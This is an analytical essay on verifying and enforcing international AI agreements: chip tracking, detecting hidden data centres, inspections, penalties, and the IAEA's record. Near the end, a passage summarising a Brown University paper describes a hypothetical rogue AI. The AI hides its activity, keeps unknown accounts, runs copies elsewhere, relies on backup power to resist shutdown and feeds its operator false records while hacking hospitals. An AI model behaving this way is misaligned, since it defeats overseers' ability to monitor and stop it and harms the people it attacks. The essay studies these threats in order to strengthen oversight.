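A fixed program, a human inspector or an AI must also decide which tests to run. The program would reveal little about the host's secrets, but its designers have to anticipate every way the host might cheat. Human inspectors can investigate anything suspicious, but they remember what they see. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that would report only a verdict. These could combine the advantages because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an AI could investigate freely and the host could then erase its memory.

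Both governments would first have to trust the AI. The inspecting side would worry that the host had studied it and learned how to fool it. Nobody knows when such a system will be reliable enough. If the AI reported a violation but the evidence stayed sealed, other governments would also have to decide whether to punish a great power without knowing what it had done. Letting the AI release a limited amount of evidence would help, but it would reduce secrecy.

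### A site with 100,000 chips

Imagine a declared site with 100,000 chips, each equal to an H100, whose owner says that it only serves customers. If the six layers worked as planned and the owner was honest, inspectors would have this evidence:

| Layer | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security | Signed records of the models that ran | Someone may have altered the chips or stolen their keys |
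| Network taps | Traffic that matches requests and replies | The taps may miss the fastest links |
| Sensors and repeated work | No sign of weight updates, and replies that inspectors can reproduce | A few chips could train within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | No reports of training | Staff may be loyal, frightened or unaware |
| Interviews | Consistent accounts | Staff may have rehearsed them |
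| National intelligence | No sign of secret orders | The spies may have missed them |

How much doubt is acceptable depends on the rule. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the halt treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, the whole site would reach it in under three hours, so occasional visits would be useless. Even if inspectors could account for 99 percent of the site's compute, the other 1 percent would reach the limit in about 12 days, though it would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's plan for an agency. The same instruments could therefore be adequate for Belfield's agency but not for the halt treaty.

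The site would also have about 11,000 false alarms an hour if every chip produced them at the rate in Kimpson's test. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms and look for patterns across many chips, but this would make it easier for a careful cheat to avoid detection.

The owner's claim could also be misleading even if nobody trained a model. In an intelligence recursion, thousands of AI agents might write code and plan experiments. Much of this work consists of running a finished model, so the power readings would look like those from ordinary use. The "customer" might be the owner's own research department, and inspectors would have to examine the requests to find out. Those requests are among the most sensitive data at the site. This problem matters especially for MAIM because its red line is automated research, not training itself.

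Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more confident about declared sites. They think cameras, sensors and repeated calculations would be enough, because inspectors could have chips switched off wherever doubt remained. They also argue that lowering the compute limit would not in itself weaken the checks, since inspectors would monitor each chip. That is true if the monitoring is almost perfect, but with a 1 percent margin of error, a lower limit makes cheating much easier. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside devices best suit rules that can tolerate some undeclared use.

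Switching off a data centre's chips would settle any doubt about what they were doing, but a site that really served customers would lose business each time. Its owner, and perhaps its government, would press the inspectors to accept weaker evidence.

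## Can hidden data centres and research be found?

Inspections of declared sites cover only the chips that a state has chosen to show, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so elsewhere. A state that kept the rules but could not rule out a secret project by its rival would have a reason to start its own. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that verification succeeds or fails on the search for hidden chips. They also expect this search to fail sooner than the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites, because it gets harder as dangerous AI needs less compute.

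### Chips with an owner but no address

Koopmanschap and Barten begin with figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large data centres, and the ones it had located housed about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the world total.

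Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is more useful against smugglers than against a great power, because they count a chip as accounted for once its owner is known, and a company could still move its chips to a secret site on its government's orders.

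Other estimates come from discussions of Plan A, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. A comment below *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, and a reply adds that this does not account for the chance of detection. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. The remaining one percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000. The higher estimate presumably includes chips that a government would divert, since a state might not declare every site it could.

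Rodriguez and Cox also report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. This finding is reassuring only while the open projects continue. Under a halt treaty, the open projects would stop advancing, and a hidden project could slowly overtake them.

### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten then consider how small a site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. The best clue to a site is its cooling equipment. The power figures below use Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

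| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | Likely |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Likely, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive to see |

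Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but they need access to the country's airspace. Electricity records require the power company's cooperation, and they are ambiguous because a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a large hospital campus.

The rating for satellites relies on one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single public study cannot establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But searching a whole country for data centres is harder than recognising one in a picture, because even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of buildings to check.

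Satellite images have already exposed misleading claims about data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites whose locations the researchers already knew, a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies.

All these ratings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to conceal a cluster as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule it out. The state could disguise the building and generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce power on this scale.

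In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause "seems enforceable" as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They add that concealment may raise this figure. This is a large qualification, because a government breaking a treaty would almost certainly conceal its site.

### How long a hidden run would take

Suppose that each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, roughly 40 percent of its top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Dividing by the number of chips gives the time for a cluster:

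| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 79 years | 790 years |

These times are based on the assumption that the chips run without a break and work together equally well in large and small clusters, and that the developer gets the run right the first time. Failures and preliminary experiments would add to them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the halt treaty, assumed arithmetic about two and a half times as fast, which would cut every time in the table by about 60 percent.

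The table is fairly encouraging for an agency like Belfield's, with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A site too small to stand out in satellite pictures would need years to complete a single training run of that size. The halt treaty is harder to police, since 1,000 hidden chips would reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. But the low limit leaves a margin between a violation and a dangerous model, because a state that had just passed it would still have used less compute than DeepSeek-V3 did.

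The margin shrinks as methods improve, because a violator who wants only to reproduce a particular ability needs less compute each year. The compute used to train frontier models, however, has doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so developers at the frontier have become more conspicuous.

If better methods reduce the computing needed for a run by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate behind the halt treaty's research ban, a run that takes a month on 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. After a little over two years, it would need fewer than the 10,000 chips that satellites can probably find. A violator could use 10,000 chips now if it let the run take ten months. If a ban on research slowed the reduction to one-fifth a year, the number of chips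 needed for a month-long run would take about ten years to fall from 100,000 to 10,000.

### Research needs few chips

The restrictions on research would provide much of the time in which inspectors could still find a forbidden training run, but violations of them are harder to detect. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers created about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s would perform that much computation in under four days.

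The halt treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a researcher could run forbidden experiments on eight without exceeding the legal limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster.

But many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and researchers need a bigger cluster to find out which. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher thinks the people who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls that figure speculative.

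His catalogue contains 28 measures:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spies, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring software on work computers |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, screening of users' requests |
| Keeping models and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Tighter security for algorithms, limits on AI that can do research |

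Some of these measures have worked elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Surprise inspections have a less encouraging record, and the right to demand them helps little if governments are afraid to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one at short notice, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

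Inspectors could look for signs of secret research by reviewing training at large declared sites. A secret laboratory might discover a better training method on a small cluster but lack the chips to use it at scale. If it then used the method at a declared site, inspectors could notice that nobody had reported it. This would not catch a state that also had a large hidden site.

Looking for hidden research could greatly reduce privacy. Researchers might have to accept monitoring software on their work devices, or work in secure rooms without their phones. Screening for forbidden research would cover users' prompts to AI models and the models' responses. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research that was still legal. He prefers automated checks that involve a person only when something looks suspicious.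 These would protect researchers from curious inspectors, but a government could still misuse the software if it chose what to look for.

Monitoring employees' computers would be of little use against a secret project in which AI did most of the research. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for research restrictions as well.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem detecting hidden violations when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

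*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States first sought 20 inspections a year. These were meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. The Kennedy administration later thought eight to ten inspections would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

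A misunderstanding made the bargaining harder. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets believed he had offered two to four, and in December 1962 Khrushchev accepted this supposed offer. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the two sides met ten times in January and exchanged technical data on seismic stations before the Soviets ended the talks. In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

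The two sides were arguing over whether seven inspections a year were needed or three were enough. Suppose that ten of the 100 tremors in a year were illegal tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 53 percent chance of reaching at least one test with seven inspections, and a 27 percent chance with three. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither government could use seismology to decide how high a chance was good enough.

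### Daley's three warnings

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws three warnings from this history. He applies them to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other.

Daley first warns that evidence of compliance often reveals secrets too. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Missile silos are easy to recognise and serve one purpose, whereas a fermentation tank might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places data centres between the two. They are large and visible, but an inspector who checked a training run might also learn which sites do military work and how quickly the country could mobilise its chips.

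The second warning is that better technology does not remove this problem. Software that can detect a forbidden training run could also combine records of chip use with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out a company's plans. A state must also consider what a rival with better AI might later infer from the same records.

The third warning is that governments decide politically how much verification is adequate. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents could assume the conditions most favourable to a cheat and then call the whole treaty unverifiable. Burr and Montford add that American data suggesting that tests were harder to identify than experts had thought turned out to be wrong. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that advances in seismology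 made the American demand for inspections seem unwarranted. Opponents of an AI treaty could always make a similar argument about a cluster slightly too small for inspectors to find.

Daley thinks these problems reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access, and the first state fears spying even more. The search for hidden data centres could be especially prone to this cycle, because inspectors might ask to enter military bases that have nothing to do with AI.

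To slow the cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check exactly what information has left the site. He also wants both countries to test these systems together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists did such work for a later nuclear test ban, but the work took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

Inspections may not have been the main obstacle in the 1963 deadlock. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing anyway, and Khrushchev's withdrawal of his own offer suggests that agreeing on a number of inspections might not have been enough. Daley also assumes that both countries want early warning of each other's progress, but a country that expected a decisive strategic advantage would have less reason to give that warning.

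### Would somebody talk?

A large secret project would have to hide its people as well as its chips. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher and colleagues add that people working on such a project might fear superintelligence, which would give them a reason to report the project.

Suppose that each member of a project had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 95 percent for a project with 300 members and 26 percent for one with 30. Careful selection of staff could make the real chances much lower, while a frightening accident could lead several people to speak out at once. Whistleblowers are therefore most likely to expose large projects, which satellites are also most likely to find.

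Intelligence services can also wrongly conclude that a hidden project exists. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies were confident that the country had hidden weapons of mass destruction, but nobody found them afterwards. Under MAIM, a similar mistake could lead a state to sabotage or bomb an ordinary data centre.

Even a correct report may come too late. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month, possibly before an agency had confirmed what the site was. A site with 10,000 would be harder to find, but it would take ten months to reach the same total, giving investigators more time to look.

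The best time to catch a large project is before training starts, while the state is still collecting chips and building the site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joined the agreement. A state that had hidden chips before joining could not add to them, but it could wait until better methods made them enough to train with.

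## Who would join, and who would punish a violation?

Only governments can punish a violation that inspectors report. Weak enforcement also keeps states from joining, because a state that doubts anyone would punish its rivals has little reason to give up its own chance at superintelligence.

### When pausing pays

Critics of a moratorium often say that every state would want to break it, because states that carried on would overtake those that stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that stopping can serve a state's own interests. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

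In the paper's model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The state that reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1, and the other scores 1 − *W*, where *W*, the winner's advantage, is between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*, which may be much more than 1. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure the paper bases on surveys of researchers. Pausing removes this risk but makes a state less likely to win.

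Let *s* be a racing winner's chance of keeping control (0.85), and *p* the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Let *σ* be the technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome harder to predict, and let *B* = (1 − *s*) / *σ*. Pausing is then the better choice if *C* is larger than:

- *W* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *p* / (1 − *s*) − 1, when the rival pauses
- *s* × *W* × (e^*B* − 1) × *p* / (1 − *s*) − 1, when the rival races

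For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1), these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is five times as bad as winning is good, a state can expect these scores:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so they will pause together only if each trusts the other to pause. Both would race if *C* were below 1.6, and each would pause regardless of the other's choice if *C* were above 8.9.

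A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both states made the same choice, it would join its rival in a pause once *C* passed 0.4, but the rival would join the leader only once *C* passed 2.8. Sharing the benefits would help, since halving the winner's advantage lowers one threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 0.3 and the other from 8.9 to 3.9.

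The model contains no punishment, but one is easy to add. For a state that sees no danger at all (*C* = 0), racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.69, and pausing is worth 0.50. A penalty of about 0.2 would therefore deter it if punishment were certain, even if the penalty did not stop the project. If inspectors caught only half of all violators, the penalty would have to be about 0.4, or two-fifths of the value of winning superintelligence, which is a large penalty to impose on a great power.

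Roussel and colleagues acknowledge leaving out several factors, including later moves, additional states, domestic politics and disagreement about how bad a loss of control would be. Their pause is also much milder than a halt treaty. It is temporary, and one of the two states still reaches superintelligence safely, which is why pausing together is worth 0.50. Under the halt treaty, both states might go without superintelligence for decades. Tan's model was more pessimistic because, in it, a state that waits always loses to its rival.

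The paper also argues that fear of losing control is growing. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. President Trump has since revoked the order, so the evidence is stronger for public opinion than for governments.

### What members would get

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes it, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted IAEA safeguards. An AI agreement could similarly give its members chips, computing services or trained models, and limit what everyone else could buy.

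Many countries would find this attractive. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries offer the processors AI needs. He suggests subsidising chips for uses such as health services and schools, and letting regional bodies such as the African Union check compliance, so that poorer countries would help run the system.

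The offer would be much less attractive to the states that matter most. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. China might still join to get better chips, which American export controls restrict. The United States would need another reason to join, such as assurance about China.

The United States has already made access to its technology conditional. Since 2007, a programme that initially covered China has let approved buyers receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each purchase, provided they accept monitoring. In January 2025 the government announced caps on how much computing power companies and countries could buy, then withdrew them in May. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Gomes takes this as a sign that governments will use market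 access to exert control. But a buyer might also conclude that access depends on price and politics, so complying with safety rules would do little to secure it.

Countries would also need to lose something by staying out. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that three would restrict exports of AI chips and two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Only the halt treaty would limit outsiders' access to cloud computing. Without such a limit, a country that could not buy chips could rent them from a company in a member state.

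### How long the chip supply gives leverage

A few companies could enforce a chip embargo. Koopmanschap and Barten report that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

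Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. But a great power would not have to hide its factories, and if China learned to make enough good chips, an embargo would lose most of its effect. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so it does not address whether the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments would accept the commercial losses.

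Smuggling also weakens an embargo. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, the price used in the halt treaty's estimates, that would buy around 5,000 H100s. That would be too few to keep up with the frontier, but enough to reach the halt treaty's training limit in about six days.

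An embargo would also suit Belfield's agency better than the halt treaty. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, a country that could not add to its chips would fall behind by a factor of 16 in two years. Under a halt, other countries would not be moving ahead, and a violator could gain on them by training on the chips it already had. The embargo would only limit how fast it did so.

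### What leaders asked for at the UN

The UN General Assembly of September 2026 gave some indication of who might join. Secretary-General Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he also called for the "responsible pacing" of AI development and compared the task to the arrangements rivals made during the Cold War to avoid nuclear catastrophe.

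Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Macron wanted countries to be able to audit AI models themselves, but said France intended to take part in the race to build them. President Lula of Brazil accused technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. President Lee of South Korea, whose country makes much of the memory that AI chips need, worried mainly that the benefits would be unequal.

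Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to start work on global AI standards when his country chairs the G20 in 2027, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for effective safeguards and international standards. WAM's *AI leaders urge UN safeguards to maintain human control over advanced systems* (2026) also reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave the problem to AI companies.

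These speeches show wide support for oversight, but much less for a halt. Most of the leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement govern countries without a leading AI company, so they were mainly asking for limits on AI projects in other countries.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and co-wrote the paper on the moratorium game, went further in Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He urged every country to halt recursive self-improvement, make AI companies liable for harm and exclude unsafe companies from its market. Countries could exclude companies without the Security Council or control of any chips. Exclusion might restrain a company that needs foreign customers, but would hardly affect a military project.

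### The IAEA's record with violators

The IAEA's inspectors do a lot of routine work. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that they had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year and reached conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. But the agency's reputation depends heavily on a few difficult cases.

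Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then improved its methods, and an agreement called the Additional Protocol gives its inspectors broader access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the protocol is voluntary, so the most worrying states can refuse it. An AI agency would need this broader access from the start, because a government could hide a data centre as Iraq hid its programme.

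Libya also enriched uranium in secret. It gave up its weapons programme in 2003 after confidential talks with the United States and Britain. The settlement therefore resulted more from great-power diplomacy than from the IAEA's formal procedure.

North Korea left the NPT in 2003, using a clause that lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement with a similar clause would let a state collect chips and expertise as a member, then leave when it was ready for a breakout. To prevent this, the halt treaty would require departing states to give up their large chip clusters, but someone would have to enforce that requirement too.

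Inspectors identified violations in Iran years before governments acted on them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations over failures to cooperate since 2019. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

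In September 2025 Iran agreed to new inspection procedures. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's uranium, Radio Farda reported. Iran cancelled the September agreement the same day.

A year later the IAEA still had access only to the Bushehr power plant. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended.

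The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but the inspectors lost track of the uranium. Any treaty that relies on sabotage as its last resort could face the same problem, because an attack on one data centre might end inspections at all the others. States might also hesitate to admit inspectors if they thought a critical report could lead to bombing. The attacks on Iran began one day after the Board's finding, although the timing does not prove that the finding caused them.

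The Security Council has not solved the problem of punishment either. When Grossi briefed it on Iran, 11 of its 15 members outvoted Russia and China to approve the agenda. No country can veto a procedural decision, but either Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Rost rates the IAEA "strong" at holding states to account and "strained" at correcting them. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, but they fit the four cases.

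### Who would punish the United States or China?

Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran were all much weaker than the countries that confronted them. The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions, and each could retaliate against anyone who imposed penalties outside the Council.

A chip embargo would be hard to use against either the United States or China. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. An embargo against the United States would need the help of its allies, including the Netherlands and South Korea, and American companies design most of the chips.

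If one of the two countries broke the agreement, the most believable penalty is probably that the other would stop complying too. No court or council would have to approve this. But if the first country had worked in secret for a year before anyone noticed, the other would restart a year behind. The penalty is also too severe for a minor breach, since neither government would want to end the agreement over one unreported building.

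Gomes proposes smaller penalties that increase step by step. A violator would first have to correct the problem and accept more monitoring. If it kept violating the agreement, it would lose its certificate, which would restrict its use of computing systems that the agreement covers. Serious violations would go to an international enforcement body, and member states could then impose export controls. The agency itself, like the IAEA, could not impose these controls.

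### Chips with a joint off-switch

Belfield also mentions chips that need regular digital authorisation, which would build the penalty into the hardware. In the version Gomes describes, an expired licence might slow the chips down rather than stop them. The penalty would be incomplete at first because ordinary chips would remain in use for years.

The hardest question is who could order a shutdown. Gomes wants several parties to have to approve it, and compares this with the locks on nuclear weapons, which require authorisation from more than one person. If three of five governments had to agree, neither the violator nor its main rival could decide alone. But three foreign governments could then turn off American data centres, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Gomes cites a warning that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

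Companies have made a weaker promise. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said that the agreement lacked effective enforcement.

### When a willing government cannot cut the power

A government might be unable to stop a project on its own territory quickly, even if it wanted to. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that if an AI escaped its operator's control in the United States, officials could not lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

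Cutting the power is the last of six steps in their account, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Step | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | It hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Close the data centre | The operator refuses, and a court order takes time |
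| Force internet companies to disconnect the site | They miss one of its connections |
| Cut off the electricity | Backup power keeps the site running |

The last problem has already occurred in two recent events, when backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. The paper adds that proposals for stopping dangerous AI concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

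Colgan and colleagues are most concerned about an AI that is dangerous but does not threaten civilisation, because officials might ignore legal obstacles in a greater emergency. Their example is an AI that a medium-sized company has adapted for cyber operations. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the company false records. The original model's developer controls neither the adapted version nor the computers running it.

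The paper covers American law and sites that run finished models, not treaties or training. A government enforcing a treaty could still face some of the same obstacles. A company accused of exceeding a training limit might dispute the measurements in court, and officials would struggle to claim an emergency.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and call a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. They assume inspectors are already inside and the site is under the agreement's control, whereas Colgan and colleagues consider cases in which the operator refuses to help or cannot be reached.

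To get the control that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, members would need national laws that let officials enter a data centre and turn off its backup power as well as its main supply. These laws would have to work quickly, because a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the halt treaty's limit in about seven hours, before most courts could hear the case. Under Belfield's higher threshold, a judge would have about a month.

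## Are these proposals steps toward fuller cooperation?

Stopping the United States or China would require inspectors, penalties and national laws that do not exist yet. Supporters of MAIM and of a modest agency often present their proposals as an early stage. They disagree about what should come next, and an early stage could make later ones harder to reach.

### What would come afterwards

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". In their conclusion, countries grow richer from ordinary AI, and their leaders see more to gain from economic ties. Once relations improve, the powers start a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision. They accept very little risk, agree on how to share the benefits, and eventually build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say who would supervise the recursion, or what would happen if one country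 wanted to go faster.

The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues might require almost as long a wait as the halt treaty. They want the accepted risk of losing control to stay near Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million. Nobody can show today that a recursion would be anywhere near that safe, so governments that kept to the limit would have to wait for advances in alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat deterrence and inspection as compatible. Their comparison of policies puts both MAIM and the IAEA under "medium control", which they recommend, and a pause and the Baruch Plan under "high control".

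Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", but the outcome they describe is less ambitious. After some years, MAIM would give way to a "more verifiably stable deterrence regime". Inspections would supplement spying and sabotage, and the threat of sabotage would remain.

Belfield expects an agency to grow in stages. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and he thinks early AI rules would likewise create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. He would leave agreements with adversaries until last, but thinks his proposed partnership among allies would make them easier to reach. Its members would have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of this information with China.

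### A sabotage regime compared with a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, and Scher later helped draft the halt treaty. Their preferred option begins with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would build it first and use it later for a halt. Another option, "Light-Touch", is roughly today's approach. "Bad lock-in" means a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship.

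| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |

Two people who favour a halt made these ratings, and they compared a halt that governments have already achieved with a standoff still in progress. Reaching the halt could itself be dangerous, and the treaty that Scher helped draft lets members bomb data centres as a last resort, so rating the risk of war as "low" seems optimistic.

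Barnett and Scher suggest that a sabotage regime would come to resemble an Off Switch if rivals could see more of each other's work and breakout took longer. Countries could lengthen breakout by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete any AI that could automate research, because it would shorten breakout even for a country with few chips. Checking that nobody had kept a copy would be very hard. This problem has become more pressing since 2025 because Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research.

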